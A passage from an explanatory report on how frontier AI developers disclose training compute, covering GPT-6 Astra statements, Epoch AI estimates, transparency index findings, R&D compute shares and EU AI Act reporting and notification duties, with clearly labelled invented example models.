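OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the filtering of personal information and the use of reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but it doesn't give the training compute, parameter count, token count or hardware. OpenAI revised the card several times that month, and the change log lists corrections to test results, rewritten passages on alignment and appendices on further products, but nothing about compute.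 OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes dozens of benchmark scores and the price per million tokens, but no compute figure.

European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so an estimate of its cumulative compute doesn't have to include the training of older weights. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists model dependencies as "Not applicable". OpenAI's summary also states that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data cover Astra and all subsequent releases in the model's lifecycle, but total compute can't be calculated from quantities of data without the number of active parameters.

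### Developers that publish figures or ingredients

Meta's account of Llama 3.1 405B is the fullest of any model in this section, giving both the total training compute and the figures needed to check it by either method. Meta also reported that training Movie Gen, its video generator, took slightly under 10^25 FLOP. In 2025 it announced Llama 4 Behemoth while the model was still in training, with enough detail for Epoch AI to calculate its training compute as 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI marks that result as preliminary, since a developer can shorten, extend or abandon a run after describing it.

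The chipmaker NVIDIA published the parameter count and dataset size of its Nemotron-4 340B model, which imply training compute of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Inflection AI published the total itself for Inflection-2. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models for businesses, reported in 2024 that its flagship model used 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, along with energy use of 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours and emissions of 2–300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI21 Labs no longer discloses any of these figures.

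Chinese developers have mostly published parameter counts and dataset sizes rather than total compute. Epoch AI used these figures to calculate training compute for Zhipu's GLM-4 (1.2 × 10^25 FLOP), ByteDance's Doubao-pro (2.5 × 10^25) and Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25), and it rates all three estimates as high-precision. Huawei also compared its compute use with that of other models. Disclosure varies even within one company. For Zhipu's later GLM-4-Plus, Epoch AI gives only a low-precision estimate of 3.6 × 10^25, which it appears to have inferred from test scores.

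DeepSeek and Alibaba released enough information about several models for Epoch AI to treat the models' training compute as known. Epoch lists 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The Qwen figure is easy to reproduce from the model's 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek became better known for its disputed cost figure for DeepSeek-V3.

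Compute estimates for companies that don't publish their own figures depend on these disclosures. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro from test scores, and checked the method on models with known compute, all from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. Without using the known figure for Qwen2.5-72B, it estimated the model's compute at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This was about twice the true figure and wrongly placed the model above the European threshold. If Chinese developers and Meta stopped publishing the figures needed to calculate compute, researchers would have fewer recent models with which to correct the method, and estimates for other developers would probably get worse.

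Developers of open-weight models also can't withhold as much as closed developers, because anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters. They can keep only the amount of training data and the details of the training run private, while a closed developer can withhold the parameter count as well.

### Fifteen models in one table

The table shows what each developer made public and, for comparison, Epoch AI's figure for the model. A dash means Epoch AI's material, which ends in mid-2025, has no figure.

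| Model | Date | Form of disclosure | What the developer gave | Epoch AI's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Nothing | An explicit refusal | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | Published figure | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | Partial ingredients | "A large fleet" of TPUv4 chips | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | January 2024 | Published ingredients | Parameters and dataset size | 1.2 × 10^25 |
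| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Cost | A sum of money | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | Multiple of another model | 40% of GPT-4's compute | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | Published ingredients | Parameters and tokens | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | Remark about cost | "A few $10M's" | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Published figure and ingredients | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP; 30.84 million GPU-hours | 3.8 × 10^25 |
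| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | Published ingredients | Parameters and tokens | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Published materials and remarks | Hardware and training time | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Remark about cost | "A few tens of millions of dollars" | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | Published ingredients | Parameters, dataset size and a comparison | 1.1 × 10^25 |
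| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | Partial ingredients | TPUs, with no number | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Nothing in the card; remarks | More than 100,000 GPUs | – |

Only two of the fifteen developers' statements include a total in FLOP. The others are in units that can't be compared without further information, which the developer usually hasn't published.

A sum of money is the hardest disclosure to convert into FLOP. A developer that spent $30 million on a run, at $2 per hour for each H100 chip, would get 15 million GPU-hours, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation. At $4 per hour and 30% utilisation, the same budget would yield only 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP. These results fall on opposite sides of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and both assume that the $30 million paid for chips alone. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI combined the cost with chip rental prices from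 Scaleway, a French company, and estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Mistral had paid 15% more per hour than Epoch AI assumed, the estimate would fall below the threshold.

Stating a model's compute as a multiple of another model's is precise only if the other model's compute is public. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, but OpenAI had refused to release GPT-4's figure. Epoch AI used its own estimate for GPT-4 to calculate 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, which is less than Inflection AI had reported for the older and weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI set this result aside and assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If both that assumption and the 40% figure are right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate. The assumption may be wrong, because developers keep finding ways to get better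 performance from the same compute.

Estimates of training compute have the widest errors when developers report vague quantities. In its database documentation, Epoch AI mentions developers who report "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, which could mean a wide range of totals. It sorts its records by whether it considers them accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. A model in the last group with a recorded value of 10^25 FLOP could have used anything from 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes both the European and the American threshold.

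### Remarks in interviews and briefings

Some of the best evidence about closed models comes from executives' public statements. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3 from training time, available hardware, and published materials and statements from the company and its owner, Elon Musk. It rates both estimates as high-precision, above its estimate for Gemini Ultra, even though Google wrote a formal paper on that model. An informal statement that gives the chips and the length of the run is more useful for estimating compute than a formal paper that omits them.

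Remarks in interviews are also less dependable than published documents. OpenAI logs changes to its system card, but nobody has to correct an interview when a number turns out to be wrong, and speakers seldom define their terms. A remark is more useful when it makes a specific claim that the speaker would have to retract if contrary facts came out.

Anthropic's comments on training cost are imprecise. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". The company described the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in almost the same terms, and Epoch AI used that description to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range. The range runs from just above the European threshold to the American one, so the description roughly indicates where the model stands relative to both, even though it doesn't mention FLOP.

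Amodei added that no larger or costlier model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is a firmer claim, because a single counterexample would disprove it. It rules out distillation from a larger teacher model, and therefore the compute used to run one, but not synthetic data from a model of the same size or smaller. The compute used to generate that data would also count towards the European total. Only Anthropic has the records that could confirm the statement.

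Several people made statements about GPT-6 Astra within a few days, with small differences. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss architecture but volunteered that Astra was "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run ever and located the chips at its Stargate site in Texas. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a published comment by OpenAI's Aidan Clark that the company had "pre-trained" on more than 100,000 GPUs there. Clark's statement covers only pre-training, and the reinforcement learning that followed may have used a different number of chips.

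Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, gave a similar number. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+" of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell NVLink72 hardware. The number must refer to GPUs, as the article's headline says, rather than server racks, as its text says. Each NVLink72 system links 72 GPUs, so 100,000 of them would contain 7.2 million, yet the same article describes plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online as a large expansion. Huang's statement supports Brockman's, but both companies have a commercial interest in the model, and neither is an independent check on the other.

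The number of chips is only one term in the hardware formula. A cautious estimate can use the peak 16-bit speed of the H100, since OpenAI used newer and faster chips. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day, passing the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in four days and the American threshold of 10^26 in 39. The total would be 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a 30-day run, or 5.1 × 10^26 for a 120-day run at 50% utilisation. Astra is almost certainly above 10^25, and very probably above 10^26, since pre-training usually takes weeks or months and these chips are faster than H100s. But OpenAI's statements don't include the duration of the run, so they don't establish that it passed the American threshold.

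"Largest" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the number of chips or to the total compute. A short run on many chips could use less compute than a long run on fewer chips. If it refers to compute and Epoch AI is right about GPT-4.5, Astra used more than 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Two further comments concern compute that an outsider couldn't classify. Brockman said that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment, without giving a share. Some of this may not be for training, because OpenAI also runs a monitoring system on the finished model that, according to its system card, uses significant compute. OpenAI also told reporters that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If those models generated training examples that OpenAI kept private, the European Commission would count the compute they used. If they only monitored the run for problems, their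 work would seem closer to the evaluations that the Commission excludes.

### Why developers publish or withhold

The two reasons OpenAI gave in 2023 for withholding details, competition and safety, remain the clearest that any leading developer has put in a formal document. Its later behaviour suggests that it no longer applies them in the same way to every detail. OpenAI refused to discuss hardware for GPT-4, but three and a half years later it announced the number and location of the chips. Brockman described the data centres as an engineering marvel. A very large number of chips impresses customers and investors, but rivals can infer little about total compute from it without knowing how long the training run lasted, so a company can advertise its scale and still keep its compute secret.

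Outside pressure has also led some companies to publish. For the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the organisers asked developers to submit reports on their own practices, and 14 did. Wan and colleagues write that several of those companies disclosed the FLOP and hardware used to train their flagship models for the first time. But in the 2025 edition, training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, and AI21 Labs had stopped publishing its figure even though it still ranked among the three most transparent developers overall.

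Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. They found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than those selling to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions about what they are buying. Even these customers may not press hard for training compute figures, since they can test a model's quality and see its price without them. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where it is weakest, and they raise the possibility of requiring it by law.

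## How much of frontier training the published figures cover

Many models have no published figure for training compute. Where a figure exists, it usually covers only the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produced the released model, and leaves out earlier experiments, abandoned runs and research.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. It lists 100 pieces of information and gives a company one point for each that it makes public. For the 2025 edition, the organisers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their flagship models, and seven did. The organisers compiled reports from public documents for another six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and scored all 13.

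Two members of the team scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise. Companies that did not take part, such as Microsoft, Apple and NVIDIA, have no score, even though NVIDIA has published enough to calculate the training compute of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

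Nine of the indicators concern compute. They cover the compute used in the final training run, the compute used including R&D, the length of the run, the type and number of chips, the compute provider, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides its compute among teams.

IBM and Writer, an American company that sells language models to businesses, met all nine indicators. Wan and colleagues report that no other company disclosed the compute used in its final training run. DeepSeek met four indicators, and AI21 Labs and Meta met two each. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each met one, by saying that they train on their own computers. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI met none. On average, the companies met 26% of the indicators, or 12% if IBM and Writer are excluded.

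Wan and colleagues also found that developers disclosed least about the models that Epoch AI thinks used the most compute. The two companies that gave totals appear to train on a much smaller scale. IBM said the final pre-training run for its Granite 3 8B model cost $2 million, and Writer said it spent about $6 million on compute. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip and 40% utilisation, those sums would pay for about 1.4 × 10^24 and 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If these estimates are roughly right, none of the 13 companies gave a total for a flagship model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

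The index gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta no credit for final-run compute, but outside researchers can estimate their pre-training compute because the companies released their models' weights and disclosed the size of the training data. With IBM and Writer, that makes five of the 13 companies whose compute is either disclosed or possible to estimate. For the other eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the index found neither a compute total nor the size of the training data.

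Google told the organisers that it endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for measuring compute but doesn't publish the results. It argued that FLOP and parameter counts, combined with other disclosures, could reveal trade secrets and help people with bad intentions reverse-engineer its models.

### Has disclosure declined?

The average score on the index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The editions differ too much to read these scores simply as companies becoming much more open in one year and losing most of that gain in the next.

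Only nine of the 100 indicators in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) are unchanged from 2024. The organisers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36. They say they made several indicators stricter so that companies would get credit only for useful information. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing less than before.

The mix of companies also changed. All 14 in the 2024 edition had agreed to write their own reports, but six in the 2025 edition had not. Reports compiled by the organisers scored about half as high as those written by companies. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to about 49, a drop of 6 points, compared with 17 across all companies. Even this smaller drop is based on answers to different questions.

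The compute indicators changed less than most, so comparing individual answers is more informative. AI21 Labs published a compute figure in 2024 but not in 2025. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously put at 1.2 trillion tokens, and its hardware description went from 768 A100 chips and 2,048 TPUv4s to "about 1,500 processors". Without these details, outsiders can no longer calculate the total compute themselves. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025.

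One of the regressions that Wan and colleagues list is debatable. Meta had earlier disclosed that it used 16,000 A100 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the chip type and a total of 7.38 million GPU-hours, but not the number of chips. The index treats this change as a partial loss of information, but it is a gain for anyone calculating training compute, because GPU-hours are more useful than a chip count alone.

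The organisers don't seem to have released a 2026 edition yet. An October 2026 article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, still presented the 2025 results as the latest. The index therefore can't show whether companies have become more open about the models they released in 2026.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period. It examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025 to see whether outsiders could estimate each model's environmental impact. It counted a model as indirectly disclosed if the developer had published training compute data or released the weights. Only 17% of models from 2010 to 2018 met this standard. Disclosure improved between 2019 and 2022 and then declined, and by the first quarter of 2025 the developers of most new models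 disclosed nothing that would support an estimate. Disclosure of training compute itself is probably less common than these figures, because releasing the weights counted even if the developer said nothing about the training data or hardware.

Luccioni and colleagues also found that in May 2025, 84% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, went through models with no disclosure. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all users, but the result suggests that such models are widely used.

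### Models above 10^25 FLOP

The transparency index covers one model per company. Epoch AI tries to list every publicly known model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and had found 33 by mid-2025. It notes the basis for each entry, so readers can count how many rely on the developer's own figures. The table groups the models by the year the developer released or announced them. A model with both a published total and published ingredients appears only in the totals column.

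| Year | Models | Developer published a total | Calculated from parameters and data | Estimated from other evidence | No estimate, but thought to be above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 17 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 2025, to mid-year | 12 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 33 | 2 | 6 | 17 | 8 |

Two models on the list, Inflection-2 and Llama 3.1 405B, have published training compute totals. Six more have known parameter counts and dataset sizes, which are enough for the simplest compute calculation. Together, these eight models make up about a quarter of the list. The yearly counts are too small to establish a trend in what developers publish.

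Outside estimates, however, became harder to make. Every model from 2023 has at least an approximate figure, but five of the 12 from 2025 have none. These five include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which do extra computation when they answer a question. Epoch AI can't reliably infer these models' training compute from their test scores, because the extra computation raises the scores too.

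Published information also covers a smaller share of the compute than of the models. The compute estimates, which cover 25 models, add up to about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The eight models with a published total, or the basic figures needed to calculate one, account for 14% of that. Much of the difference comes from Grok-3, which makes up more than a third of the sum. Without it, the eight models' share would be about 23%.

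Even less information is available for 2026. No closed developer appears to have published the total training compute for a frontier model released this year, and outside estimates lag behind releases. Epoch AI's research summary links to polling data from July 2026 but still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

According to the same summary, training compute for frontier language models grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Either growth has slowed a great deal or developers have carried out larger runs that nobody outside has been able to measure. OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra don't establish which is true, because they omit the length of the run. Lower estimates may exist for some 2026 models, but they wouldn't show how large the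 biggest runs have become.

### What a final-run figure leaves out

Even a complete list of final training runs would omit most of what developers spend on computing for research and development. Before a final run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates how three companies divided their spending between this work and the final runs.

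| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), two Chinese developers, had to disclose their R&D compute spending to sell shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI numbers come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

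Neither Chinese company disclosed the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu worked backwards from training compute:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (H × U × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

H is the peak speed and U is the utilisation, as in the hardware method, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu assumed a rental price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training, with lower values for reinforcement learning. They compared each period's spending with the models released about three months later, because developers pay for computing before they release a model.

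These percentages are less precise than they look. The video generator Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training total, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding all Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, but that understates the share for its other models because the R&D spending still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers fees paid to other companies but not the cost of its own hardware, so the true share for final runs may be below 12.3%. The differences between the companies may not be meaningful, but final runs account for well under half of the spending at all three.

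Spending also doesn't translate directly into FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle while researchers decide what to try next. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, divides its budget as OpenAI did. If chips were equally efficient in all its work, its other R&D would use about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If they were half as efficient outside the final run, that work would use about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and Heron's published figure would cover 18% of the total instead of 10%.

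IBM and Writer reported budgets for building a model, and these vary even more. IBM put the total for Granite 3 8B at $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. The final pre-training run was therefore a fifth of the total, or a third without data processing. Writer reported about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for R&D, which Wan and colleagues read as 80% for the final run. Writer's share may be so high because its budget covers one model, while the figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai include all of each company's research in the period. A company can also include shared research in a model's budget or leave it out.

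The European Commission's cumulative total would include some of the missing compute. Denain and Wu count generating synthetic data as R&D rather than as part of the final run, whereas the Commission counts it towards a model's total if the data stay private. The companies don't report compute for synthetic data separately from compute for experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap the Commission's definition would close.

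Whether the rest of the gap matters depends on what the figure is for. Someone judging how capable a model might be has little use for the compute spent on failed experiments. Someone judging how fast a company could develop its next model, or what it would cost a newcomer to reach the frontier, would learn more from the R&D total. Denain and Wu suggest that a competitor who already knows which ideas work could reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. For this reason, they expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive.

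Filings for public share sales may provide more data than AI companies' technical documents. Denain and Wu say the lack of reliable spending figures is the main constraint on extending their comparison, and they hope OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX will disclose more if they sell shares to the public. These filings would give spending in dollars, so outsiders would still have to estimate the FLOP.

### Unreleased models and abandoned runs

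A model that is never released can be missing from the public record entirely. Epoch AI finds large models by checking new releases, leaderboards and popular downloads, and an unannounced model appears in none of these. It also has no public model card where the developer could report its training compute.

Denain and Wu left out models that the three companies served directly to customers without a public release. They doubt this affected their results much, because the companies probably either released their largest models of 2025 or built the private ones by lightly retraining the same base models. Their argument doesn't cover models that a developer keeps for its own staff.

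Unreleased models can matter to outsiders because developers use them to build other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that companies use for sensitive internal work such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining their infrastructure. It quotes Anthropic's statement that the company used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of development. It also points out that Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos before releasing it, so a developer can be open about an unreleased model.

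Suppose the developer of Osprey, the invented model with a cumulative total of 11.1 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it private and releases only the smaller model trained on Osprey's text. The smaller model counts as 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP under the European Commission's rules. The developer could publish that figure and comply fully with the rules, but the public record would contain only about a tenth of the compute behind the two models.

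Charnock and colleagues want developers to report what share of the compute used to run models inside the company goes to internally deployed models. They would accept figures in FLOP, GPU-hours or tokens, averaged over the month before publication. They argue that training compute alone can understate what an internal model can do, because a developer can improve its results by running it for longer on each task. A sudden rise in internal use could also show that a company is automating more of its research.

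Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that publishing these numbers could reveal business plans or push competitors to automate faster. They suggest that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or other trusted parties. The proposal would reveal more about internal models, but not their training compute, which is a separate quantity. California's law and the European code of practice both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies what developers should disclose about it.

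Outsiders have even less evidence of abandoned training runs. Such a run may use as much compute as a released model, but it leaves outsiders no product to test and no model to attribute the compute to. Epoch AI lists Llama 4 Behemoth only because Meta described it during training. If Meta had said nothing and stopped the run, outsiders would have had no reason to record its compute.

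## What European Union law requires developers to report

Two duties in the European Union's AI Act can require a developer to disclose training compute to the European Commission, though not to the public. Every company that places a general-purpose model on the European market must keep a file on the model that includes its training compute, and must hand over parts of the file if the Commission's AI Office asks. A company whose model will take more than 10^25 FLOP to train must also notify the Commission without being asked, usually before training begins.

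### What goes into the file

Article 53 of the Act requires developers to keep a file, and Annex XI lists its minimum contents. The European Commission summarises these as the model's architecture, its training process and data, the computational resources and the energy consumption. A code of practice written by independent experts sets the level of detail. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office published the code on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states endorsed it on 1 August.

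The chapter on transparency contains the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which companies can fill in for each model. The form marks each item for one or more of three recipients: the AI Office, the national authorities that enforce other parts of the Act, and the businesses that build products on the model.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
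| Training compute | At least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Method of measuring or estimating it | A description | A description | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion | The same range |
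| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, fills in this form. The AI Office could obtain the total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and enough other numbers to recalculate it from the model's size and data. A national authority could learn that the total is on the order of 10^25 FLOP, that Heron has between 100 and 500 billion parameters, and that it trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens. With those figures, the architecture formula gives between 1.2 and 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the authority could at least tell that Heron is above the threshold for systemic risk. A business customer would get only the parameter range.

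The form has an entry for the total number of parameters but no separate one for active parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Osprey, the other invented model, an official who put the total into the formula would greatly overestimate the compute. The developer can choose what to include in its description of the design, so it could mention the active parameters there.

Article 53(5) also lets the Commission set a binding method of measurement through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the Commission can adopt by itself. It doesn't appear to have adopted one, so companies that use the form describe whatever method they chose. The closest thing to a standard is the Commission's counting rules and 30% margin of error, which are guidance, not law. A binding method for energy, at least, seems unlikely soon. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities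 for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed energy reporting among the subjects to set aside that year.

### How the Commission gets the figure

The developer keeps the file until the Commission requests it. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending the request. Lawyers may answer on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they supply.

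National authorities must request information through the AI Office. So must the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, and it must also show that it needs the information for its own tasks. Oliver and Bommasani, who led the working group on transparency, add in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that a request will cover only the items in the form that are strictly necessary for the task. This wording would make it hard for the AI Office to collect every company's compute figures just for reference.

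Business customers get their part of the file without asking. They can also request more information if they need it to understand what the model can and can't do, and a company that has signed the code should normally reply within 14 days. A customer could in principle request the training compute this way, but it would have to explain why testing the model wasn't enough, and the developer could refuse on the grounds that the figure is a trade secret.

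Article 78 of the Act requires anyone who receives information from the file to keep it confidential and protect it against theft. Oliver and Bommasani encourage companies to consider publishing some of it, but companies can decide not to. The only document about training that every developer must publish is the summary of training content, and the Act doesn't require it to include compute. Signatories keep each version of the file for ten years after the model goes on the market, so the AI Office could ask in 2036 about a model from 2026.

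### Open-source models below the threshold

The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The published information doesn't have to include training compute. The developer of an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore never have to record the figure for a regulator, although it should still track the total in case the model approaches 10^25 FLOP.

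Lawmakers reasoned that an open release already makes a model transparent. An open release does reveal the model's size, but not the amount of training data or the chips used. Open developers must still publish a summary of their training data because, as the European Commission explains, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about that data. The same could be said of compute, but the exemption covers it.

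The licence has to let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rules out research-only licences and licences that require a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. It also rules out charging for access, even indirectly, for example by showing paid advertisements on the only website that hosts the model. Many models whose weights anyone can download may fail one of these conditions.

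The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, so the developer of an open model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must keep the full technical documentation and notify the Commission, just as the developer of a closed model must.

### Notification before training

The duty to notify is stricter because it has a deadline. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives developers two weeks from when a model meets the condition for systemic risk "or it becomes known that it will be met". Training a large model takes months of planning, and a company has to reserve chips in advance. The European Commission concludes that developers can estimate cumulative compute before the main pre-training run starts, and expects them to do so.

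A notification must contain the developer's estimate of training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations. The European Commission gives 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP as an example.

Kestrel is a dense model with 190 billion parameters, and its developer plans to train it on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer approves the plan and reserves the chips on 11 January 2027. It then knows that Kestrel will pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it must notify the Commission by 25 January. Pre-training starts on 1 February and lasts 90 days. At a steady pace, training reaches the threshold on 12 March, more than six weeks after the notification deadline. If the developer has signed the code's safety and security chapter, it must also have a written framework for managing the model's risks within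 four weeks of notifying, by 22 February at the latest.

Merlin is smaller, and its developer estimates the cumulative compute at 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer therefore doesn't have to notify anyone when training starts, but it must keep monitoring the total. Merlin goes on sale in May 2027. On 6 September the developer approves a further round of reinforcement learning that will take 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. It must give notification by 20 September. If the extra training runs for six weeks from 4 October, Merlin passes the threshold on 1 November, and the additional duties that come with systemic risk apply to the developer from then on.

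Merlin's developer might object that the Act's recital on cumulative compute refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", and that Merlin was already on sale. The Commission would answer that all of a developer's later work on a model belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. The extra training also arguably comes before the deployment of the improved version. The Commission's reading seems more sensible, since a developer could otherwise stay under the threshold by releasing an early version and finishing it afterwards. But only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

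A company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model heavily enough to become its provider must also send a notification with the same two pieces of information.

The rules are less clear for models that a developer keeps for itself. The duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. If Osprey's developer used it only to write training text for a smaller model on sale in Europe, it is debatable whether Osprey was essential to that product. A model that only helps the company's researchers appears to fall outside the rule, so the Commission might never receive a figure for its training compute.

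If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can place the model in the systemic-risk category and impose a fine. The additional duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision. But the Commission first has to find out about the model, and if the model is unreleased, that would probably depend on an employee or business partner coming forward.

### Contesting the classification

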